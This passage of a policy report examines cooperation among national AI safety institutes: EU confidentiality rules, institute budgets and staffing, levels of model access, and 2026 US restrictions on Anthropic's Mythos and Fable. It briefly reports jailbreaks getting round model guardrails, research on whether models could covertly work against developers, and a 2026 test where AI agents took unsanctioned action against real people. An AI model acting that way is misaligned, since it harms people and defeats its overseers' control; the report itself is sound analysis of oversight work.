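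The British debate over statutory powers also affects whether the UK institute could qualify for an arrangement with the Commission. It probably could if Parliament made it a regulator, as PoliticsHome proposed. Under the Commons committee's plan for a separate regulator, only the new body would qualify, even though the institute has most of the technical skill. The committee's plan has other advantages, but the institute would depend on the new regulator for anything confidential from the Commission.

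The restriction follows from a general duty of confidentiality combined with an express permission for one group of foreign bodies; the fifth paragraph does not contain the word "only". The Commission may have other options. The fourth paragraph preserves existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. It does not seem to create new rights, but the AI Office could probably warn its partners of an urgent danger without sending them the developer's documents. The office can also share a developer's secrets if the developer agrees. It needs no permission from developers to share its own test designs or general lessons about measurement, as long as these do not reveal what it learned in confidence.

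France is better placed than the other national members because the limit on foreign authorities does not apply inside the EU. The Commission can exchange confidential information with the French authorities that help apply the Act, and INESIA could benefit if it works for one of them.

A partner institute might instead try to see the material by testing a model for the Commission as an independent expert. But under the July rules, the Commission must consider any contracts an expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months when judging its independence. The UK institute and the US center test models under agreements with developers, so the relationships that give them much of their experience could count against them. An appointed expert must also keep what it learns confidential, so an institute could help the AI Office with a test and still be unable to use the results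 at home.

### Whether a regulator discourages sharing

Article 78 limits what information the AI Office can pass on, but partners may still not want to send it any. The Centre for Future Generations suggested in 2024 that the office's dual role might make it harder to win companies' trust. This concern extends to the other members of the Network. Developers cooperate with voluntary institutes because a bad result carries no penalty. If the institutes share their results with the Network, some will reach the AI Office, which can penalise developers. The institutes will therefore withhold findings to keep the developers' trust.

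This only partly explains why developers cooperate. Some companies told the Centre for Future Generations that they chose to work with the UK institute because it did the best work. The evidence is anecdotal, but developers plausibly value skilled testers who find flaws before criminals do. Companies may also cooperate to avoid stricter rules later, as Araujo and colleagues noted. A critical finding does not necessarily end the relationship. According to Digital Watch, the British and American institutes tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and found that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safeguards, could make it give answers its safeguards should have prevented. Anthropic still let the UK institute test Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch in 2026.

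A fine of 3% of turnover would harm a developer far more than public criticism, though, so Anthropic's behaviour does not show how a developer would react if a voluntary test led to a fine. The absence of a penalty probably matters to developers, along with the other reasons.

Findings shared in the Network could reach the staff who enforce the Act, because they work in the same office as the AI safety unit, which represents the AI Office at meetings with other institutes. An official who hears from a colleague abroad that a model's safeguards fail is unlikely to ignore it when the office chooses what to evaluate next. Article 92 seems broad enough to let the office act on such a tip.

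A tip from a foreign institute would not be enough to fine a developer. Testers can break the safeguards of most models with enough effort, and their success alone does not put the developer in breach of the Act. The Commission would have to show that the developer had failed in a duty, for instance by ignoring the risk. It would probably want to repeat the test itself, since the developer could challenge the institute's methods in court.

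Even if an institute keeps a finding out of the Network, a developer that sells in the EU cannot rely on that to keep the finding from the AI Office. An institute that finds a flaw will usually tell the developer so that the company can fix it. Once the developer has the report, the Commission can request it under Article 91 if it needs the report to assess compliance, and a developer that leaves it out of its answer risks a fine. The Commission must know about the report or word its request broadly enough to cover it. The developer might also object that its agreement with a foreign government forbids disclosure, and it is uncertain how an EU court would treat that objection.

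Giving documents to the Commission could expose an institute's secret test questions. Under the July rules, anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for formal proceedings accepts that the developer under investigation may get access to them. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions. The outside experts may not show the documents to the developer, and in exceptional circumstances the Commission can withhold a document if disclosing it would do too much harm. Correspondence with "competent authorities" is exempt, but it is unclear whether this includes a foreign institute that is not a regulator. For cases about AI systems, the European Parliament and Council exempted only the correspondence of EU and member-state authorities, so a British or Japanese institute has less protection than a French authority.

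This gives voluntary evaluators some reason to withhold findings, but the claim that they do so because of the AI Office is an inference. They would withhold many findings anyway. An institute that has promised a developer confidentiality must keep the findings covered by that promise from Japan and Kenya as well as the EU. Institutes also have security reasons for not sharing details of dangerous capabilities. The AI Office's presence makes a difference only for results that a developer would let other institutes see but not a regulator. These are likely to be unpublished findings about particular models on sale in the EU.

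Methods are much easier to share. Sharing a better way to elicit a model's capabilities does not implicate any company in a breach, and a partner loses little if the AI Office uses it. Since December 2025, the Network has concentrated on methods. This focus may have suited the members partly because one of them is a regulator. But the British and American governments had their own reasons for moving away from the language of safety, so the change is weak evidence that the AI Office caused the others to hold back.

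### What partners gain from legal duties

Defenders of the AI Office can reply that regulation creates evidence that voluntary testing would never have produced. In the EU, the developer of a model with systemic risk has to evaluate it, assess the risks and document the work whether or not an institute asks. The developer can then give the documents to the UK institute or the US center with little extra work, and those institutes can ask for them knowing that they exist.

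Other members can also benefit indirectly. If the AI Office persuades a developer to strengthen a model's safeguards, the company may well release the same version everywhere, since maintaining a weaker one for other markets would be extra work. The AI Office must publish its decisions on AI systems, including the companies' names and any penalties, so partners will be able to read at least the main reasoning. With employee-level access, its staff may also learn things about testing that voluntary institutes cannot learn through an API, and the staff can share the general lessons.

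Each of these benefits has a limit. A company can respond to EU rules by releasing a model there late or not at all, as the figures Smith cited suggest some already do. Legal duties may also make companies less candid in their documents. Oxford Law Blogs warned of "defensive opacity", in which companies redact or withhold documents. Engineers may also speak more freely to a tester who cannot fine their employer. The law probably produces more evidence, but some of it may be less useful than what a trusted voluntary evaluator can obtain.

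The larger difficulty is that Article 78 gives the AI Office no clear way to share a developer's confidential documents with a British or Japanese institute, even though those institutes can send the office findings that may help it bring a case. This imbalance could discourage partners even if no developer objected to the exchange. EU legislators could ease the problem by adding public testing bodies to the foreign authorities in Article 78, under the same confidentiality conditions, but they left the article unchanged when they amended the Act in July 2026.

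## Money, staff and technical depth

The AI Office can compel a developer to provide a model, but it still needs people who can test it. Members of the Network differ greatly in funding and technical staff. The UK institute has about eight times the annual budget of the US center and employs more than 100 technical staff. A member's resources limit how much it can contribute to a joint test and how far its partners can rely on the results. Differences in resources are easy to misjudge because governments announce sums for different periods and count different things.

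### What each member spends

The best-known figure for the UK AI Security Institute's funding, £240 million, covers four years. It comes from the government's multi-year budget settlement of June 2025, which Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported. DSIT (2025), the institute's parent ministry at the time, later published an annual breakdown of £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, so the £240 million excludes the 2025/26 funding. The institute's website gives its funding as £66 million per financial year, but the ministry's plan gives that amount only for 2025/26.

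The plan amounted to a 9% cut followed by a freeze, although DSIT described the money as enough to maintain current operations. With 2% annual inflation, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what about £56.5 million bought in 2026/27. DSIT called its figures a guide and kept the right to move money between programmes. DSIT is now being merged into a larger department for business, innovation, science and trade. Computer Weekly reports that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, expects the merger to take 12 months, which he equated to three generations of frontier models.

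In October 2026 the government added £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The announcement does not give the period the money covers. If the institute spent it evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, its budget would rise to £100 million a year.

The US center has received $10 million in each of three successive fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The fiscal 2026 agreement, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, provides "up to" $10 million for the center and at least $55 million for the AI research and measurement work of NIST, its host agency. Congress sets the amount every year, so the center cannot plan four years ahead as its British counterpart can. A bill in the House of Representatives would give the center $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay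 Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million. He proposed that sum in an amendment but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need.

For most other members, the available figures are older or less complete. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations listed C$50 million over five years for Canada. For Singapore, it listed a S$50 million grant made in 2022 to set up the research centre that became the country's institute, which comes to S$10 million a year if the grant also covers five years. The AI Office had €46.5 million in set-up money, but this was for the whole office, and only one of its five units specialises in AI safety. The Centre for Future Generations called Japanese and French funding "unclear". Japan has since planned to enlarge its institute. INESIA, the French member, seems to have no budget of its own and to rely on the agencies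 it coordinates.

The figure usually cited for Australia is A$29.9 million. Over four years, the normal span of Australian budget estimates, that would be about A$7.5 million a year. Both the total and the period are less well documented than the British and American figures.

Staff numbers are harder to find than budgets. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, says the UK institute has more than three times as many staff as the US center.

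| Member | Annual budget | Staff | Technical staff | Year and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | About A$7.5m, if A$29.9m covers four years | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | Announced for an institute starting in 2026; unconfirmed |
| Canada | C$10m on average | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | 2024–2029 federal budget; Centre for Future Generations |
| European Union | No reliable annual figure; €46.5m to set up the whole AI Office | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | 2024; Centre for Future Generations |
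| France | Unclear; probably no separate budget | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | 2024; Centre for Future Generations |
| Japan | Unclear | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | 2024; Centre for Future Generations |
| Kenya | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | No decision on an institute by October 2024 |
| Korea | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | None |
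| Singapore | S$10m, if the set-up grant covers five years | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | 2022 grant; Centre for Future Generations |
| United Kingdom | £60m, before the additional £120m | More than three times the US center's | More than 100 | Budget for 2026/27, DSIT; staff in 2026, Transformer; technical staff, undated, AI Security Institute |
| United States | Up to $10m | Less than a third of the UK institute's | No reliable figure | Budget for fiscal 2026, Federal Budget IQ; staff in 2026, Transformer |

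A missing figure makes joint work harder to plan from the outside, because the size of a budget is a poor guide to how many biologists or security experts a member could assign to a test. An institute with a missing figure is not necessarily small, and its government is not necessarily keeping the number secret.

### Comparing Britain, the United States and Singapore

Comparing the British, American and Singaporean budgets first requires converting them to annual figures. Britain's £240 million over four years is £60 million a year, the American $10 million is already annual, and Singapore's grant is S$10 million a year, assuming it covers five years. Mint, which calls the UK institute the world's best-funded agency for testing cutting-edge models, gives the £240 million alongside the American annual budget without saying that the British figure covers four years. A reader who compared the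 two directly would wrongly conclude that Britain spends 32 times as much.

The second step is to convert the budgets to US dollars, using exchange rates from late October 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gave £120 million as $161 million, or about $1.34 to the pound. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gave the same sum as S$205.2 million, which makes a Singapore dollar worth about 78 US cents. At these rates, the UK institute has about $80.5 million a year, the US center $10 million and the Singaporean institute $7.8 million.

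The result agrees with Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), which puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Transformer gives a lower ratio, with the British budget almost six times the American one. It may have divided £60 million by $10 million without converting the currency, which gives exactly six, or it may have counted the budgets differently.

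At the exchange rates of recent years, Canada's C$10 million a year is worth around US$7 million, which is less than the American budget and close to the Singaporean sum.

Britain's institute remains the best funded even when its grants to outside researchers are excluded. The AI Security Institute says it has more than £15 million for these grants, which can produce useful research but do not give it more testers of its own. Even if all £15 million came out of a single year's budget, the remaining £45 million would be worth about $60 million, six times the American total.

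The British total could also include money that the institute attracts from others. The AI Security Institute says that the Alignment Project, a fund it leads for research on making AI systems behave as intended, had reached £27 million by February 2026, including partners' contributions. Adding all of that to one year's budget would bring the British total to about $117 million, nearly 12 times the American one. This overstates the budget, because some of the £27 million is probably the institute's own money and the 60 projects it supports are unlikely to finish within a year.

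Grants matter more lower down the budget ranking, where the American and Singaporean budgets differ by only about $2.2 million. According to the UK government, the Alignment Project offers researchers up to £1 million each, so two outside grants of that size would put the Singaporean institute ahead of the US center in funding.

Counting borrowed staff makes a larger difference. If the US center could use everyone who works on AI at NIST, the relevant American budget would be at least $55 million, and Britain's lead would shrink from eight times to about one and a half times. But a fair comparison would then also include British spending outside the institute. The October package included £165 million for an AI biosecurity initiative and £70 million for a centre that uses AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also reports £40 million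 for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents where AI agents act outside their instructions.

The Australian and French members, which rely on outside experts, would also rank higher if borrowed staff were counted. France's INESIA would rank last by its own budget, but perhaps near the middle by the number of experts it can call on.

For a joint test, a staff count that includes borrowed experts is more useful than one that leaves them out, provided that their employers will release them in time. When a developer unexpectedly offers a new model, an institute can reassign its own employees within a day, but it may need weeks to negotiate for a specialist who works at a university or another agency.

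### What a frontier evaluation requires

Evaluating a frontier model requires experts in the risk being tested as well as experts in AI. The tasks have quickly become harder. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* rates cyber tasks by the experience a person would normally need to complete them. In 2023 models could do apprentice-level tasks, which require less than a year's experience. By 2025 they had started to complete tasks that typically require more than ten years. For chemistry and biology, the report compares laboratory instructions written by models with a baseline set by PhD-level experts.

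An institute needs people of similar seniority to write such tasks and recognise a good answer. A junior security analyst could have set a demanding test in 2023 but would struggle to do so now. Each subject also needs its own specialists, because a virologist cannot replace a network security expert. The UK institute spent two years testing models in cyber, chemistry and biology before it published the trends report, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

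Machine learning engineers do the rest of the technical work. They connect the model to tools, elicit its capabilities and check the logs. This work has become more laborious with the testing of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher moving to the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that older methods checked only whether an agent had booked the correct flight. An agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake in the process, so the evaluator has to examine every step. Software can sort through the records, but people still have to judge the difficult cases.

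How much computing power an institute needs depends on the model it is testing. It can test a model on the developer's servers through an API, but it still needs machines for its tools and for the simulated networks on which it tests the model's hacking skills. An open-weight model requires more computing power because the institute has to run the model itself on specialised chips. The UK institute has priority access to national computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. It shares them with other researchers, so they are not part of its budget, but few other institutes are likely to have anything comparable.

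Using commercial models can also be expensive. According to HM Treasury, OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits to Britain's new AI biosecurity laboratory, which will work on detecting biological threats. If a testing institute accepted credits on this scale, it would depend on the companies it assesses for much of its resources.

Some of the work also requires secure rooms and staff with security clearances, partly because a developer may share details of its safeguards only if the institute can protect them. A university can build secure rooms, but may find it harder than a ministry to get clearances for its researchers, especially those from abroad.

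Testing AI agents safely takes technical skill. In July 2026, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test at the UK's AI Security Institute (*Incident Report*, 2026). Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no evidence of real-world harm, but they had no monitoring designed to track the test in real time.

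*What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) argues that the institute Germany decided in June 2026 to create will need continuous monitoring, strict limits on external access and independent review of serious incidents. These precautions make every dangerous test more expensive. A new institute has to pay for much of this before it produces its first result, so small units are relatively expensive to run.

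All this usually takes weeks. The experts have to agree on the questions, engineers have to adapt their tools to the new model, and someone has to investigate surprising results before the institute reports them. Developers can make the work harder by offering access only shortly before release. A large institute can then assign more people, while a small one has to test less.

### What 10, 30 or 200 people can do

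A rough calculation shows how an institute's size affects the evaluations it can run. Suppose that a full evaluation covers cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, and the ability to act autonomously. Each subject needs four specialists, and another four engineers handle computing and security, for a total of 16 technical staff. The work takes them four weeks. Suppose also that half of an institute's employees are technical and the rest work on policy, administration and relations with developers. These figures are illustrative, and real evaluations vary widely.

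A unit of 10 would have five technical staff. It could cover one subject, repeat part of another institute's test on an open-weight model, or review methods. It could also contribute knowledge that larger members lack, such as fluency in a language. One of the Network's joint exercises tested agents in nine languages, and more cybersecurity experts in London would not have helped judge the answers in most of them. INESIA has published an essay on testing with limited resources, which any unit of this size would have to do.

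A unit of 30 would have 15 technical staff, almost enough for one full evaluation at a time, but it could not keep up with the industry. The US center works with five developers. If each released three generations of models a year, the rate Tarassenko suggested, a single team spending four weeks on each of the 15 models would need 60 weeks to test a year's releases. It would have to skip some models or test them less thoroughly, and would have no time to prepare better tests for the next generation.

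A unit of 200 would have 100 technical staff, enough for six such teams. They could evaluate 78 models a year, so testing 15 would take about a fifth of their time. They could spend the rest on research and on developing the tests. The UK institute seems to work somewhat like this. It studies cyber misuse, safeguards, how to oversee models that do not behave as intended, how AI could influence people's opinions and how society can become more resilient. It also publishes testing software that other institutes can use without paying for its development.

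The calculation treats technical staff as interchangeable, which makes the larger units look more flexible than they are. Even an institute with 100 technical staff may have only a handful of people who can judge advice about a particular pathogen. If two developers ask for biological tests in the same month, its cyber experts can do little to help.

The US center probably falls in the middle of this range. If each employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, its whole budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. At the same cost per employee, the Singaporean institute could pay for about 31 people. Both could do serious technical work, but neither could cover every major risk in every new frontier model on its own.

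### Whether money is the binding limit

The people who can test frontier models can usually earn far more at the companies that build them. An institute with little money cannot hire many of them, so it finds fewer flaws, and developers and foreign partners have less reason to work with it. On this view, money is the main obstacle to cooperation, and larger budgets would do more than new laws or agreements. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science and technology official, made part of this case in July 2026 when he told Congress that the US center needed resources to attract talented people for "tours of duty" in government, FedScoop reports.

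The US center is a good test of this argument because it has a small budget but is well placed in the country where most frontier developers are based. Transformer reports that the center is widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano. If it still achieves less than its position suggests, a lack of money could be the reason.

OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable mention several weaknesses found by the UK institute and none found by the US center, according to Transformer. Both governments' testers had relationships with these companies, so the UK institute's larger staff could plausibly explain the difference. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the US center more money and support, the Associated Press reports.

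This comparison is weaker than it looks, because developers decide which findings to mention in their documentation and the center may have reported some privately. In June 2026, the US government also stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models, and in August members of Congress were still trying to find out why. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether an institute has found little or isn't allowed to publish what it found.

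A larger budget would not have made senior officials listen to the center's evaluations or given it stable leadership. The center seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the administration's export controls took the model offline, but Transformer concludes that the test had little influence on the decision. The center has also lost two directors in 2026, one after four days.

Britain is the opposite case. Money helps an institute build a good reputation, and the Centre for Future Generations noted that within 81 days the UK institute had recruited people with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies. But the institute lost access to Claude Mythos 5.1 despite being the best-funded tester in the Network, and its budget could not have prevented this. Wählisch points out that an institute without legal powers may also endanger its access if it criticises companies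 too forcefully.

Britain's new biosecurity laboratory, agentic security unit and infrastructure centre will compete with the UK institute for many of the same specialists. Some recruits will come from universities or industry, but others may move from one public body to another. More spending on AI security could then raise salaries without giving the Network many more experienced testers, at least until universities and companies train more.

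An extra $10 million a year would add about 12% to the British institute's budget, double the American institute's and more than double Singapore's. The smaller institutes would gain the most from it when testing open-weight models, which they can do without a developer's consent. Money is probably the main limit on this testing for members such as Singapore and Canada, and pooling staff or equipment could ease it.

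An institute cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's consent, whatever its budget. A small institute that gets consent may still lack the budget to make full use of it. The US center also needs the American government's permission to publish its findings or share them privately. Without that permission, its partners could learn little more from its findings, even if it had the $100 million a year that Obernolte thinks it needs.

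## Who gets to test frontier models, and who can refuse

A developer can refuse to let an institute test its model, and in 2026 the US government showed that it could also stop a developer from giving an institute access. In June it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users of its two newest models. In September it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to wait months for a model that the UK institute had tested before launch.

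### Five levels of access

Access can mean anything from an ordinary customer account to a copy of the model itself.

| Level | What the tester gets | What it makes possible | Known cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | The released model with its safeguards on | Checking how the product behaves for ordinary users | Any institute, wherever the model is on sale |
| Early interface | A connection to the model before release | Finding flaws while the developer can still fix them | UK institute with Mythos, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra; US government with Fable 5 |
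| Safeguards removed | The model with some or all refusals and filters off | Measuring what the underlying model can do | Nearest cases: UK institute and ENISA with Mythos |
| Internal material | Documents, code, training data and unfinished versions | Checking how the developer trains and monitors the model | Four private evaluators at OpenAI |
| Weights | The trained parameters | Running and altering the model without the developer | Any institute, for open-weight models |

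Anthropic's Fable 5 is a version of Mythos with extra guardrails to make it suitable for the public (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). A tester with access to both models can ask each for help with the same cyberattack and see how much the extra guardrails block. Mythos may have some safeguards of its own, so it only approximates a model without any. In June 2026 a British minister told the House of Lords that the UK institute was one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to both models before release, according to Westminster Brief.

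Private organisations have the best-documented access to internal material. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the agreements OpenAI announced in November 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, the four organisations can use source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). They can also talk to the engineers responsible. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. The AI Office can demand much of the same material by law, but it would probably learn less from a formal demand than an evaluator does from months of working with the engineers.

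Developers of closed models guard the weights most closely, because anyone who has them can run the model without permission. Even the host country's government seems not to have them. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that China is stealing weights from American companies, which would give it more access than the US government has. This is a commentator's judgement, but it fits what is known of the American agreements.

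Those agreements date from August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum with the American institute. The agreements provided for access to major models "prior to and following their public release" but were not legally binding, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024). The UK's AI Security Institute relies on similar voluntary arrangements. It also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, which it says it has expanded. Such an agreement can cover joint research without entitling the institute to access any particular model. Pre-release tests by most other members of the Network are poorly documented, and many of those members probably start with public products and open-weight models.

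### Three sources of leverage

A government can influence a developer's choice of testers in three ways. The host country can order a developer to withhold a model, or make a request that the company would find risky to ignore. A government with a large market can set conditions for selling there. An institute with skilled testers can offer the developer something useful, such as a list of flaws to fix before criminals find them.

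Only the developer's host country can easily keep a model from everyone else. A country with a large market has little leverage over a developer that does not plan to sell there. Useful testers give a developer a reason to cooperate, but the developer may still have to turn them away if its own government objects.

The UK institute gets access to models mainly by being useful to developers. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says the institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models and publishes its methods and findings on Inspect, its open-source testing platform. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Lords in May 2026 that the institute was one of the only labs in the world to have worked with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models. A developer can therefore get an assessment informed by experience with competing models, which its own staff cannot easily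 provide.

### April and May: the developers choose

Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. According to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026), the company gave the preview to roughly 200 organisations, including the US government, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme aimed to find and repair weaknesses in important software before attackers could use them. The UK institute was among the first bodies outside the United States to test the model, while the EU had to lobby for access.

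Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos in late May, but that the two sides then argued for months over the type and scope of that access. ENISA is separate from the AI Office and does not enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its access could help the EU defend its networks without allowing the AI Office to test the model.

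The UK institute's technical usefulness best explains Anthropic's choice. Had market size been decisive, the EU would have come before Britain. Host-country control does not explain the choice either, because the US government had not yet imposed any public restriction on foreign testers. But Anthropic may also have preferred a tester that could not fine it. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to start in August, and a developer could reasonably hesitate to show the EU its most dangerous model shortly before then. Either motive would have led Anthropic to the UK institute, so we cannot tell from the sequence of events which one mattered more.

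The EU's power to keep Mythos off its market gave it little leverage because Anthropic was not trying to sell the model widely.

OpenAI was quicker to cooperate with the EU. It seems to have offered a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5 in May, although that date is less well documented than the access that followed. By 10 September ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The EU's market could have mattered more here, since OpenAI wanted to sell its models in Europe and had good reason to stay on good terms with the Commission. It could also have wanted to look more cooperative than Anthropic. Either way, OpenAI chose to cooperate, and the Commission had no enforceable right to the model in May.

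### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official later confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

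The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Just Security, 2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. This law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to companies that export chips to China, but they usually named particular customers, whereas the June order covered every foreign national in the world.

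The government acted after a partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, reported a way around Fable's guardrails that gave access to abilities close to those of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It added that the US government, the UK institute and others had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a method that worked across a wide range of cyber tasks.

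Both sides could be right about the facts, since a narrow flaw may be harmless in a weak model but alarming in one that can exploit security weaknesses faster than defenders can repair them. Anthropic objected mainly to the standard, because every developer's safeguards have narrow flaws and a government that recalled models for such flaws would have to recall nearly every model. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

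Constantin reports that some early testers of Mythos kept the April preview after the shutdown, including two American companies, the security firm Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco. The same article says that ENISA was cut off. But Bloomberg reported that ENISA was still negotiating at the time, so it may have lost an offer rather than a model it was already using.

The government restored access within the US first. In late June it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for around 100 US organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Bloomberg reports that foreign institutions still did not know whether they would get access to Mythos.

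According to a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reported by Reuters, Anthropic agreed in return to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable "and future models". The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first major use of US export controls directly against AI models rather than chips. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners. OpenAI complied, but said this should not become the long-term default.

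Host-country control clearly decided this episode. The UK institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards, but the order, as Anthropic described it, contained no exception for allied governments. The size of the European market made no difference either. Anthropic obeyed the order within hours, even though it lost revenue in both Europe and America while the models were offline.

### September: ENISA gets Mythos 5, and Britain misses Mythos 5.1

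Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and made it available only to some US organisations. The UK institute did not get to test it. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing.

Nine days later the European Commission confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic". Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) notes that selected partners had received the model three months earlier. ENISA got the model that British testers had examined before June, but not version 5.1, the better model with which Anthropic was then replacing it.

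Billon (2026), in *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5*, says that ENISA's test took place under Article 55 of the AI Act, which sets duties for developers of models with systemic risk. The Commission's statement did not mention Article 55. The Commission had been able to enforce the Act since 2 August, and Anthropic may have wanted to settle the matter before receiving a formal demand. But Anthropic made its offer to ENISA in May, before those powers began, and the negotiations continued through the weeks when the US government restricted the model. Market power may therefore have helped ENISA get Mythos 5, but only after Washington had stopped blocking it.

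It is less clear who decided to withhold Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to partners at home and abroad, which suggests that the government had a say. But Ticong points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Mythos 5 had also been restricted to selected American organisations, yet the UK institute could still test it. British officials told the Financial Times that they saw a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies, which would make Anthropic at least partly responsible.

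The UK institute's director, Henry de Zoete, gave the fullest official account in a September letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter of 7 September, that the committee had been asking to meet the institute since July and that the institute had finally offered a date when Members of Parliament would be away.

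In a letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access" to Mythos 5.1. He added that the institute was in daily contact with its industry partners, including Anthropic, and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The quoted text presents the exclusion as a general rule rather than a decision against the institute. That is reassuring about the institute's reputation, but it also means that years of useful work had not earned the institute an exception.

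### The White House request and its reversal

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had met Trump in New York two days before the report, on a trip during which he proposed that the institute take a leading role in AI safety.

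The request probably explains why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, and LBC directly links the two. But Politico did not say when the White House made the request, and if it came after 1 September, it cannot have caused the original decision. Anthropic also had its own reason to defer to Washington, having promised in June to work with the government on future releases.

The effect on other models is less certain. ITPro suggested that Anthropic had also declined to submit Claude Opus 5.5, launched on 22 September, but neither company had confirmed this when ITPro published. The Indian Express notes that British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. Mythos 5.1 is the only model the institute is known to have missed.

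The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had changed its position after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. The next day Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list the others, so it is unclear from the announcement whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he also credited a recent summit with King Charles III that had brought ministers and technology executives together.

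Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between Politico's report of the request and the Telegraph's report of the reversal, so it covers only the period when the restriction was publicly known. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without British testing on 1 September, 40 days before the reversal became public. The institute would normally have started its tests before the launch, so the real interruption was longer than 40 days.

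The host country decided both to impose the restriction and to lift it. British diplomacy persuaded the White House to lift it, and the institute's usefulness probably strengthened the case. NDTV Profit describes the result as "preferential access" for the UK institute. If that is accurate, the reversal helped only one member of the Network. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

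### The American case for going first

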